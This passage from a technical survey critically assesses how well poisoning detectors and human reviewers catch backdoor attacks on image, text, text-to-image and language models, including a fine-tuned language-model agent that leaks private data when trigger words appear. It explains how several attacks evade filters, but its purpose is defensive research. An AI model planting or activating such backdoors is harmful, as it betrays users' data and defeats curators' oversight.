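*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack whose trigger never appears in the training data. The researchers placed 100 poisons among 800 images and gave the spectral check the identity of the poisoned class. The check flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of these was a poison, though for one pair the check found almost half of the poisons. Random selection would have caught about 17, so for most pairs the poisons were less unusual than the clean images along the direction the check chose. The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of separation between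 the poisons and the target class. They may be right, but whitening might reveal a difference, and Hayase and colleagues list this attack among those on which defences like theirs still need testing.

The original check did much better when Qi and colleagues tested it on 150 label-consistent poisons in CIFAR-10. It removed 94.4% of them, averaged over three runs, and SPECTRE removed them all. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time without a defence, so the result fits the pattern in the table, where the check worked on the strongest attacks. The two teams also used different networks, which could explain some of the difference between their results. The original check missed about eight poisons on average, and the retrained networks still classified 40.8% of triggered images as the target class.

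Activation Clustering removed an average of 33.3% of the poisons over three runs of the same test, probably because it removed all of them in one run and none in the other two. That combination would also produce the 62.2% attack success rate measured afterwards.

In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the spectral check easily detects an earlier clean-label attack on video classifiers, which used the same patch for every poison of a class. They instead fit the perturbation to each image, and report that both the clean-label and dirty-label versions of their attack evade several established defences. Because the perturbations vary, the poisons have less in common, which should weaken any method that searches for a shared direction.

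### Backdoors with overlapping features

All these checks assume that a backdoored network gives poisons and clean images separable features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence has to make some assumption about the data or the attack, because otherwise the task is ill-defined. It describes defences that rely on separable features as effective against a broad range of attacks, but not against an attacker who deliberately violates the assumption.

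Qi and colleagues built two such attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, without controlling the training. In both, some of the training images with the trigger keep their true labels, so the network can't fit the data by predicting the target class from the trigger alone and has to combine the trigger with the image's natural features. The triggers also vary among the poisons, and a stronger trigger at test time helps the attack succeed despite the correctly labelled images.

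The table compares these attacks with the ordinary versions of BadNets and Blend on CIFAR-10. Each attack has 150 mislabelled poisons, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Poisons removed by spectral check | By Activation Clustering | By SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
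| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

Overlapping features weakened the attack, with the blended trigger's success rate falling from 89.0% to 76.5%. In another experiment, the researchers kept the 150 mislabelled poisons and increased the number of correctly labelled triggered images from 0 to 450. SPECTRE's recall fell from 67.3% to zero, and the attack success rate fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. Adap-Patch lost little strength compared with BadNets, but its test-time patches are plainly visible.

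The attacker also can't escape detection simply by using fewer or more poisons. When Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary Blend attack to 50 poisons, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them. When they increased the adaptive attacks to 1,000 mislabelled poisons, the features became much easier to separate, because the trigger was common enough for the network to learn a strong signal for it.

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch evade the feature checks, but they still need mislabelled images, such as a ship labelled "bird". In the CIFAR-10 study by Zeng and colleagues, professional inspectors caught nearly nine in ten poisons of that kind. Label-consistent poisons would get past most inspectors, but they did not escape SPECTRE.

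Qi and colleagues also found that the poisons and clean images still differed in feature space, though much less than in ordinary attacks. They measured this by using the poisons' true identities to find the flat boundary that best divided the two groups. A defender can't draw that boundary without knowing which images are poisons. Other attackers have made the two groups indistinguishable by controlling the training process, but Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could do the same.

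## Tests on poisoned text and image-caption pairs

An attacker can shift every pixel value in an image by two levels out of 255 without a viewer noticing, but a reader can see any new word, swapped word or moved clause in a sentence. Adding a word such as "not" can also make the label wrong. (Attackers can insert characters that a screen does not display, but a program that lists the characters in a file finds them immediately.) Researchers who call poisoned text stealthy therefore usually mean that it reads naturally to someone who hasn't seen the original and still fits its label.

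Most of the tests use text classifiers. A common dataset is SST-2, about 7,000 training sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Four kinds of trigger recur:

- A rare word, such as "cf" or "bb", inserted at random.
- A fixed sentence, such as "I watch this 3D movie", dropped into the middle of another.
- A sentence structure, in which the attacker rewrites every poison to open with a clause beginning "when" or "if".
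- A style, in which the attacker rewrites every poison as biblical English, for example, or as a tweet.

### Perplexity filtering

The standard automatic check on text asks how surprising a language model finds it. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, each based on the words before it, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m}\right)^{1/m}.$$

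A perplexity of 12 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely words. ONION, the best-known filter of this kind, measures the perplexity of the text with each word left out in turn, then removes the words whose absence lowers it by more than a set amount. The table shows the calculation with invented probabilities.

| Text | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
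|---|---|---|
| the film cf was great | 0.1, 0.05, 0.000001, 0.01, 0.05 | 209 |
| the film was great | 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.05 | 12 |
| the cf was great | 0.1, 0.000001, 0.01, 0.05 | 376 |

Deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from 209 to 12, while deleting "film" raises it, so the filter removes "cf". A trigger sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie" escapes because each word is likely after the one before. Deleting any single word leaves the rest in place and may make the text less fluent.

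Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, prove a limit on the perplexity that remains after a deletion. (NLP is natural language processing.) Their result, for a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one, rearranges to

$$\frac{\text{PPL after}}{\text{PPL before}} \le C\left[\frac{f \times \text{PPL before}}{q}\right]^{1/(m-1)}.$$

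Here $f$ is the frequency of the deleted word, $q$ is the frequency of its two neighbours occurring side by side, and $C$ is very close to 1. Deleting a rare word must lower perplexity if its neighbours normally go together.

The exponent makes the fall smaller in longer texts. Suppose the trigger makes up one word in 10 million, its neighbours make up one word pair in 10,000, and the perplexity is 200. Under the formula, the minimum fall is about 10% in a 17-word tweet but only 0.7% in a 230-word review. A fixed cut-off that works for tweets could therefore miss the same trigger in a long review.

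### Detection success and false triggering

Before this work, attack papers mainly reported accuracy on clean inputs and attack success. Yang and colleagues add two measures, for two different observers.

The detection success rate measures how often a filter would find the trigger for whoever runs the system. The filter deletes each word of a text in turn, measures the perplexity of the remaining text, and flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. Detection succeeds if the flagged words include the trigger word or, for a trigger sentence, more than half of its words.

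The false triggered rate estimates how often ordinary users would set off a backdoor by accident. The researchers insert fragments of the trigger into clean texts and count how often the model gives the attacker's label. With the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", the full sentence produced that label 96.0% of the time. The fragment ending at "friends", which many honest reviewers might write, produced it 94.4% of the time. A clean model made the same errors on about 6% of texts. Users who keep getting wrong results could expose the backdoor without looking for it.

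The table gives both measures for a rare word, a whole sentence and SOS, the attack Yang and colleagues propose. SOS activates only when several chosen words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", all appear.

| Dataset | Rare word detected | Sentence detected | Sentence falsely triggered | SOS detected | SOS falsely triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 99.96% | 0.04% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 8.4% |
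| Amazon reviews | 99.5% | 0.02% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.3% | 0.01% | 72.0% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Twitter | 69.6% | 0% | 88.0% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Jigsaw comments | 70.4% | 1.2% | 99.2% | 1.9% | 10.3% |

The filter does worse on the last two datasets, which test for toxic language. The researchers suggest that such texts already contain rare swear words, which the filter may flag instead of the trigger.

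The detection rate comes without a false positive rate. The filter flags a tenth of the words in every text, clean or poisoned, so when it catches a trigger word in a 230-word review, it also flags about 22 words outside the trigger. A sentence trigger counts as detected only if the filter flags more than half of its words, which can be impossible in short texts. In an average tweet of 17 words, the filter flags two or three, too few to detect a trigger of six or more words. The 0% detection rate on Twitter is therefore weak evidence of how natural the sentence looked.

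SOS keeps false triggering low by adding correctly labeled training texts that contain only some of the trigger words. The attacker then changes the model's internal representation of the trigger words and delivers the finished model. As with WaNet, the customer never sees the training data, so the SOS results apply to triggered inputs, not to poisoned training examples.

False triggering has also become a measure of stealth for large language models. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) fine-tunes models to send out private data when a query contains certain words. With a one-word trigger, 0.8–1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries set off the backdoor, and with a two-word combination, at most 0.3% did. This is an easier test than deliberately inserting part of a trigger, which ordinary queries rarely contain. The paper also treats a drop of less than 1% in general benchmark scores as evidence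 of stealth. Both results describe the fine-tuned model, and a person or filter reading the fine-tuning data might still notice the triggers.

The student searches for backdoored passages described earlier came closer to that task, but they were small.

### Manual checks on a triggerless text attack

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, adapt feature collision to text. They take training sentences that already have the attacker's chosen label and replace words with synonyms until the sentences' features are close to the target's. They reject any version that strays too far from the original meaning or exceeds a perplexity limit. About 40 poisoned sentences were enough for nearly 100% attack success on SST-2.

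In the first of two manual checks, three annotators judged whether 300 examples from the poisoned training sets had correct labels. They judged 99–100% of the labels correct for the triggerless attack, compared with 71–80% for a rare-word attack and 83–93% for a sentence-structure attack, both of which change labels.

This comparison provides very little evidence about the triggerless poisons. If the 300 examples had all been poisons, the two attacks that change labels should have scored close to zero, so most of the examples were probably clean. Gan and colleagues attribute their score partly to using fewer poisons. The percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests 100 examples per attack. Poisons made up less than 1% of each training set, so 100 random examples would contain fewer than one on average, and even 300 would contain only about two. The annotators may therefore have judged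 hardly any poisoned texts.

The second check mixed 40 poisons with 160 clean texts and asked three annotators whether a machine or a person had written each one. The researchers report macro F1, the average of one score for each class. Each score combines the share of texts in that class that the annotators identified with how often they were right when they chose that class. An annotator who guesses would score at most 50 on average.

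| Dataset | Rare word | Sentence structure | Triggerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 86.7 | 68.1 | 50.9 |
| AG News | 83.3 | 74.4 | 68.3 |

The annotators did better than guessing on AG News, but on OLID they were guessing or close to it. Their score of 68.3 on AG News is about the same as the 68.8 someone would get by catching 20 of the 40 poisons and wrongly flagging 20 of the 160 clean texts.

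The question also favours the attacker, because a text can look odd without looking machine-made. In one published example, "sleepless in seattle" becomes "sleepless in vancouver", and in another "developing" nations become "developed" ones. The labels are still correct after both changes. The researchers describe their examples as fluent and natural, but a curator who knows the film might question the first change, and the second reverses part of the sentence's meaning.

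Perplexity also can't show whether the poisons escape notice, because the search was designed to keep it low. The OLID poisons had an average perplexity of 379, compared with 1,226 for the real tweets. A filter that looks for text that is too fluent for its source might catch them, but ONION looks only for words that make a text less fluent. On AG News, the poisons were less fluent than the clean texts, with a perplexity of 245 compared with 188.

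A poisoned text can have a good perplexity score and still make little sense. The sentence-structure attack's SST-2 poisons had a perplexity of 232, almost equal to the clean texts' 235, but the attack rewrote a phrase about an hour and a half of joyful solo performance as "when you were an hour, it was a success".

### Seven annotators and ten attacks

In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, Wencong You and Daniel Lowd tested several stealth claims on the same texts. They compared five existing attacks with five versions of their own attack, AttrBkd, each derived from one of the existing ones. AttrBkd's trigger is a single stylistic feature, such as old-fashioned diction, which a language model (Llama 3) writes into each poison. The poisons made up 5% of SST-2.

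Seven students, all adult native speakers of English with no other part in the project, did three tasks for $18 an hour:

1. They labelled 220 texts as positive, negative or unclear. The set had 20 texts from each attack and 20 clean ones.
2. They compared 20 clean texts with the ten rewritten versions of each, and rated the similarity in meaning and in style from 1 to 5.
3. They looked at pages of 20 texts, ten clean and ten poisoned, and picked out those that seemed likely to be poisons. Each page had one poison from each attack, and the task covered 400 texts in all.

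The first two tasks and a practice round with explanations taught the students what poisons look like. Half of the texts in the third task were poisons, far more than a curator would meet. Both the training and the high share of poisons should make detection easier than in practice. But each page showed only one example of each trigger. A curator of the real poisoned dataset would have almost 350 texts with the same trigger, and could notice that one review in 20 is written in the style of the Bible.

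The attack invisibility rate is the share of poisons missed. ParaScore, in the last column, is an automated measure of paraphrase quality, and higher values should mean better paraphrases.

| Attack | Attack success | Label judged correct | Poisons missed | ParaScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addsent (fixed sentence) | 95.7% | 69% | 22.1% | 0.939 |
| SynBkd (sentence structure) | 80.6% | 18% | 37.9% | 0.911 |
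| LLMBkd, Bible style | 99.6% | 87% | 36.4% | 0.883 |
| LLMBkd, tweet style | 95.9% | 100% | 54.3% | 0.884 |
| LLMBkd, plain rewriting | 10.9% | 100% | 93.6% | 0.913 |
| AttrBkd from Addsent | 72.0% | 100% | 72.1% | 0.898 |
| AttrBkd from SynBkd | 99.8% | 100% | 64.3% | 0.917 |
| AttrBkd from Bible style | 99.7% | 93% | 45.0% | 0.896 |
| AttrBkd from tweet style | 97.3% | 100% | 64.3% | 0.906 |
| AttrBkd from plain rewriting | 83.3% | 100% | 76.4% | 0.905 |

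SynBkd fails the label test badly, although the attacker never changes a label, because its rewriting loses so much content that readers no longer see the original opinion. An attack designed as clean-label can therefore look dirty-label to readers, and some of SynBkd's success may come from the wrong labels.

The label figures come from only a few texts, because the researchers dropped any text that a student had left blank. The students agreed with 92.9% of the clean labels, which would fit 13 out of 14 texts, and the other percentages below 100% are consistent with totals of 13 to 17 texts. The paper's remark that most attacks using language models had better labels than the clean data therefore depends on a difference of one or two texts.

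The detection figures come from 140 judgements per attack. AttrBkd reduced detection most clearly where the original attack was crude. The miss rate rose from 22% to 72% for Addsent and from 38% to 64% for SynBkd. For the Bible and tweet styles it rose by only 9 and 10 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the average gain of 15.6 points comes from Addsent.

The students caught between 24% and 55% of the AttrBkd poisons, so "invisible" is too strong a word for these poisons. The only attack they almost never noticed was the plain rewriting, which has no deliberate style. They flagged just 6.4% of those texts, but the attack hardly worked. If that 6.4% approximates their false alarm rate, their sensitivity to the AttrBkd version derived from tweets was about 1.2, the same as in the WaNet test.

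### Automated scores against human judgement

Many attack papers use automated scores instead of human readers. You and Lowd applied six of these scores to 2,000 pairs of texts per attack. They found that neither of the two they examined most closely, ParaScore and a sentence-similarity score called USE, correlated strongly with people's judgments.

Across the ten attacks in the table, the correlation between ParaScore and the share of poisons missed is about −0.1. Much of the disagreement comes from Addsent, which had the highest ParaScore but was the easiest to spot. Its score was high because inserting five words leaves nearly everything else in the text unchanged. The BadNets patch scored well on SSIM and LPIPS for the same reason. Without Addsent, the correlation rises to about 0.5, though nine attacks are weak evidence. ParaScore may have some use for ranking paraphrases, but it cannot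 be used to compare a paraphrase with an insertion.

Perplexity worked less well. On SST-2, inserting "I watch this 3D movie" at a random place lowered average perplexity by 123, so by this measure the altered sentences were more natural than the originals. One likely reason is that the originals are lower-case fragments with odd spacing, which already have high perplexity. On AG News, a similar insertion raised perplexity by 30. On a dataset of blog posts, every attack lowered it by about 22,000, so the drop can't reflect differences between the attacks.

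### Seven automated defences

The same paper tested seven defences against clean-label attacks. The next table averages the success rates of five of those attacks: Addsent, SynBkd, and three that use a biblical style (StyleBkd, LLMBkd and AttrBkd).

| Defence | What it does | SST-2 | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| ONION | Removes words that raise an input's perplexity | 88% | 97% | 98% |
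| STRIP | Alters copies of an input and checks whether the predictions vary | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| RAP | Adds a rare word to an input and checks whether confidence drops | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| BKI | Finds words with an outsize effect on the model and deletes the training texts that contain them | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| MDP | Hides parts of an input and compares the effect with that on a few known examples | 62% | 60% | 94% |
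| BadActs | Pulls unusual internal values back to the normal range | 50% | 11% | 95% |
| CUBE | Clusters the training texts by their features and removes outliers | 38% | 21% | 62% |

The first four had no effect. ONION has no single strange word to remove from a trigger sentence or a biblical rewriting, which is consistent with the near-zero detection rates Yang and colleagues reported. It does work on the triggers it was built for. In tests by Gan and colleagues, it cut the success rate of one rare-word attack from 100% to 40.3% and that of another from 100% to 17.8%. Their own attack still succeeded 98% of the time, as expected, because its target text contains no trigger for ONION to delete.

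Only BKI and CUBE examine the training data. The other five act on inputs after training, so their failure does not show that the poisons would get past a curator. As with the image filters, a low attack success rate after CUBE does not show how many poisons it found.

CUBE and the students often caught different attacks on SST-2. CUBE reduced the success rate of the tweet-style attack from 95.9% to 0%, although the students had missed more than half of its poisons. The students caught 78% of the Addsent poisons, but CUBE left that attack's success rate at 95.2%. A curator who used both would have had a good chance of catching either attack.

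AttrBkd gets past the first four automated defences rather easily, as the researchers say it does with most. But on SST-2, CUBE cut the success rates of all five AttrBkd versions by more than half, from 72–100% to 20–44%. These rates are still too high for a defender to accept, and CUBE did much worse on blog posts.

None of the seven defences ranks the training texts by their loss on a clean model, although the attack seems vulnerable to such a ranking. To strengthen every attack, You and Lowd train a clean model and choose the poisons to whose labels the model assigns the lowest probability. A loss filter would rank these texts highest, though a person checking them might keep them, as with label-consistent images.

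### Image-caption pairs

A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions, which serve as the labels. Most backdoor attacks on these models use mismatched pairs, such as a nude picture with an innocent caption. A person can find the poison by comparing the picture and caption, and so can a program that scores how well they match.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, presents an attack that adds faint noise to an image and rewrites its caption with a synonym and a new sentence structure. According to the paper, the image and caption still match, and the attack evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

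Papernotes' unofficial summary of *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that three annotators looked at 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 150 clean ones and marked every poisoned pair as consistent. Its figures call for some caution because its two results tables give different success rates for the same scenario (99.4% and 97.2%).

That result supports the claim about consistency. The annotators found no poison among 50, so the true detection rate for annotators like these is unlikely to exceed about 6%. But the summary mentions no mismatched pairs that the annotators should have rejected, the same gap as in the Megatron and InvLBA tests.

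Consistency is also a weaker claim than the one in the title. A picture can match its caption even if the picture has visible noise and the caption reads badly. In the Papernotes summary's example, "A happy woman is talking on cell phone" becomes "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". The meaning survives, but a curator could find the wording stilted. The summary gives no side-by-side comparison of the pictures. It reports a bound of 0.10 on the noise, but this applies to the image generator's compressed code for a picture, so it does not limit the change to any pixel.

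The automated results in the summary are also weaker than they look:

- Content filters flagged none of the poisoned pictures and all of those from two earlier attacks. Such filters look for nudity and similar content, and the new poisons are ordinary photographs with added noise. Passing the filter does not show that a detector of noise would miss them.
- The captions had an average perplexity of 145, against 153 for clean captions. The trigger is a common synonym in a grammatical sentence, so this filter was never likely to find it.
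- A similarity score between picture and caption averaged 65%. The summary does not give the score for clean pairs, which a reader would need to interpret it.

The attack also leaves a trace that judging pairs one at a time would not reveal. To stop the backdoor from responding to the synonym or the sentence structure alone, the attacker adds 150 harmless pairs with only the synonym and 150 with only the structure. These pairs reduce the rate at which either half of the trigger sets off the backdoor from more than 80% to less than 5%. Including the 50 poisons, the attacker has planted 350 of the 3,650 pairs, almost 10%. The synonym and the unusual sentence structure each appear in at least 200 captions, so a curator who counted words and sentence openings and compared them with those in similar captions might notice both.

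*Silent Branding Attack* reports that hiding logos in training images does not reduce the agreement between images and text, so checking that agreement is a poor test for this kind of poison. The attacker can add anything the caption doesn't rule out. For example, a caption that describes a man with a backpack is still accurate when a logo appears on the backpack.

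## What a detection result proves

Even when a check on training data is very accurate, most of the examples it flags can be clean. Deep k-NN compares an image's label with the labels of its neighbours in feature space. Peri and colleagues planted 50 poisons in each feature-collision attack, and Deep k-NN caught 799 of the 800 poisons in total while flagging 0.6% of the clean images. At those rates, a filter run on 50,000 images containing 50 poisons would flag nearly all the poisons and about 300 clean images, so only about one in seven flagged images would be a poison.

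The calculation is easiest with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{poison} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\text{number of poisons}}{\text{number of clean images}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

This filter's recall is about 166 times its false positive rate, which is a strong result. But clean images outnumber poisons 999 to 1, so the odds that a flagged image is a poison are only 1 to 6. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% for a flagged image to be equally likely to be poisoned or clean.

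Attacks on web-scale datasets can work with even rarer poisons. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker can backdoor a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, by poisoning 0.01% of its training pairs. In a million pairs, a filter with Deep k-NN's rates would flag 100 poisons and 6,000 clean pairs.

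Which detection errors matter depends on what the defender wants. To remove poisons, a developer can delete every flagged image, because losing 300 clean images out of 50,000 hardly affects the model. To prove that someone attacked the dataset, the developer needs a low false positive rate. Many defences require a small set of trusted images, and a defender building one needs a filter that passes no poisons.

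### Proving that an attack took place

Counting flags may not show whether a dataset is poisoned. If a filter flags 0.6% of clean images, a clean dataset of 50,000 would produce about 300 flags, and one with 50 poisons about 350. Chance typically moves the count by only about 17, so 350 looks suspicious. But if the filter happens to flag 0.7% of the clean images in a developer's data, it will raise 350 flags without any attack.

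False positive rates can vary by much more than that. *TraceGuard* (2026) ran its filter for poisoned image-caption pairs on data with no injected poisons, so every removal was an error. The filter removed 5–10% of each single-source collection and 20% of an equal mixture of three sources. Within the mixture, it removed 5.73% of the pairs from the validation set of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and 41.42% of those from CC3M, a collection gathered from the web. A curator who saw so many removals from CC3M might have suspected tampering in that source. Requiring several of the filter's six features to agree did not eliminate the errors.

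Detectors that examine a finished model have the same problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) set the alarm threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models, and this threshold caught every backdoor tested. But two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the published false positive rate within only one training recipe. For the Qwen family of language models, the threshold rested on a single clean model, so another clean model from the same recipe would have an even chance of scoring higher.

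Agreement between detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several detectors may respond to the same innocent property of a model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a United States research programme in which several teams built detectors for backdoored models. In most rounds, 4–14% of the clean models were candidates for "natural vulnerabilities", which the evaluators chose by looking for clean models that the teams' detectors often misjudged.

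A detector can also correctly flag a trigger that no attacker planted. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that tennis balls act as a natural trigger in ImageNet, because a small change to a test image can make a classifier answer "tennis ball" although nobody altered the training data. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M, a dataset that developers use. The same backdoor was in a popular open-source model released by OpenCLIP. Removing the examples responsible makes sense, but there may be no attacker to blame.

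Mathematical guarantees may cover only one kind of error. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a test that compares datasets through the sets of plausible labels that models trained on them output, and proves a limit on how often the test misses poisoning. If the test raises no alarm, a developer therefore has good grounds to believe that the data contain no effective poison. An alarm is convincing only if false alarms are rare, and the paper offers experiments on this but no proof. The practical version of the test also needs some clean data.

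Curators usually need evidence from outside the filter to show tampering. They can look for a pattern that the flagged images share, compare a file with an older copy, or check where it came from. Web-scale datasets are often only lists of links, and Huang and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a dataset by buying $10 worth of expired domains. If a flagged image comes from a domain that changed hands after the list was compiled, the change of ownership is much stronger evidence of tampering than the flag.

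### Choosing images to trust

Before proposing META-SIFT, Zeng and colleagues tested whether existing methods could find a clean subset of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Each method scores every image for how suspicious it is, and the researchers kept the 100 least suspicious images in each class. None of the methods needs clean data:

- Class mean measures an image's distance, in pixels, from the average image of its class.
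- Inverted class mean measures the distance from a typical image of the class, which the defender reconstructs from a model trained on the suspect data.
- The spectral method uses the score from the spectral check.
- Early loss treats the images with the lowest loss after five epochs as the most suspicious.
- Self-influence estimates how strongly each image affects the model's training loss.

The table shows the share of clean images among the 100 chosen from the poisoned class. In the label-flipping attack, 1,000 cat images have the label "dog".

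| Method | Label flipping | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% |
| Class mean | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Inverted class mean | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Spectral | 82.7% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Early loss | 69.0% | 82.0% | 92.4% | 67.0% |
| Self-influence | 72.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

Twelve of the 20 results were no better than random choice. Even the best method for each attack left between 6 and 24 poisons among the 100 images. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the purity of a random selection of 100 images typically varies by 3 to 5 points.

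The zero is not due to chance. Under Narcissus, every image that the inverted class mean selected was a poison. The Narcissus trigger strengthens whatever the network associates with the target class, so a picture reconstructed from the network probably resembles the poisons more than it does real dogs.

Early loss fails on mislabelled images because, as with FLIP, there is no trigger to help the network fit the wrong label, so the method ranks these images among the safest. When Zeng and colleagues gave a fifth of the images random labels, about 90% of the images early loss selected as safe were mislabelled.

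These failures are compatible with the near-perfect recall of Deep k-NN on feature collision and of SPECTRE on label-consistent poisons. Those experiments tested each filter on an attack that leaves the trace the filter measures. Peri and colleagues also had a network trained on clean data. Zeng and colleagues tested each method on four attacks that leave different traces and gave it no clean data.

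Even high recall would not be enough for this purpose. If 2,500 of 50,000 images are poisons and a filter removes 95% of them, 125 remain. A developer who then draws 100 of the remaining images at random has about a 23% chance of getting at least one poison.

### Defences with impure reference sets

Zeng and colleagues also measured what happens when a few poisons end up in a supposedly clean reference set. They tested five defences:

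- The frequency detector looks for triggers in an image's fine detail.
- MNTD decides whether a finished model contains a backdoor.
- Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a backdoored model by retraining it on reference images to which they have added likely triggers.
- MW-Net uses the reference images to decide how much weight each training image should get when some labels are wrong.

| Defence | What the figures measure | Clean reference set | Impure reference set | Poisons in the impure set | Guessing or no defence |
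|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Triggered images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 | 50% |
| MNTD | AUROC | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy on test images | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 | 70.0% |

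The frequency detector did far worse than guessing, probably because it learned from the poison in its reference set to classify the trigger as normal, and the other poisons carried the same trigger. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU was affected more than Neural Cleanse because it adds triggers to fewer of the reference images, so a few poisons can more easily outweigh the repair.

The frequency detector and the other defences worked about as well with references chosen by META-SIFT as with clean ones. With META-SIFT's references, I-BAU cut the success rate of BadNets to 10.7%, compared with 96.6% when the references were drawn at random from the poisoned data. But META-SIFT relies on most of the data being clean. When half of the data were poisons, 12% to 32% of the images it selected were poisons, depending on the attack.

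### Footprints in the image, the features and the weights

Researchers can also test a stealth claim by measuring an attack's traces directly instead of running a filter. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, they did so for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. They call each measurable trace a footprint and looked for footprints in three places:

- In the image, they used the pixel norms and similarity scores discussed earlier.
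- In feature space, they used the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the poisons form a group of their own, and DSWD, which measures how far the trigger shifts the features of test inputs.
- In the weights, they examined the network's channels, the parallel filters that make up each layer. UCLC estimates how strongly a channel can amplify its input, and TAC measures how much the trigger changes a channel's output.

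The table gives each attack's average position among all the attacks, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. DFST is a backdoor whose trigger changes the picture's style, and DFBA plants a backdoor by editing a trained model.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
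| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack had a small footprint in every space. Grond came closest, with a value of 0.42 in its worst space. BppAttack made only small changes to images but left some of the larger traces inside the model.

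The researchers describe clean-label attacks as leaving a large footprint in the image and a smaller one inside the model. That description fits Narcissus, but the only other clean-label attack they tested, Grond, had an image footprint below the middle of the range. Grond's attacker also controls the training, so the pattern may not hold for clean-label attackers in general.

Measures within one space agreed fairly well. The average rank correlation within a dataset was 0.69 among the image measures, 0.61 among the feature measures, and 0.50 among the weight measures. Across spaces, it was −0.09 between image and features, −0.28 between image and weights, and 0.42 between features and weights. An image-similarity score therefore gives almost no information about whether an attack's features stand out.

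The negative correlation between image and weights suggests that attackers who hide a trigger better in the image leave more of a trace in the weights, but the evidence is thin. When the researchers accounted for several models coming from the same attack, the 95% interval for the pooled correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. They had stronger evidence that measures agree better within a space than across spaces, with a gap of 0.50 and an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

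These footprints are also relative. Adap-Patch's 0.23 for features means that it left less of a trace than most of the other attacks, but a defender might still notice it. A large footprint also doesn't guarantee that a defender could find the attack. Only UCLC can be computed from the model's weights alone. The other measures require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned examples, and a defender may have neither.

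### Small footprints of failed backdoors

A backdoor that the network never learned leaves little trace in its features or weights. On Imagenette, BppAttack's TAC was 59.2 when it poisoned 5% of the data. When it poisoned only 0.3%, the attack almost never worked, and its TAC was 0.39, the lowest of any attack on that dataset. That lower figure alone would make BppAttack look extremely stealthy.

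The same attack can leave larger or smaller footprints depending on the random seed used in training. Across five seeds on CIFAR-10, WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and its footprints were smaller in the two runs with weaker backdoors.

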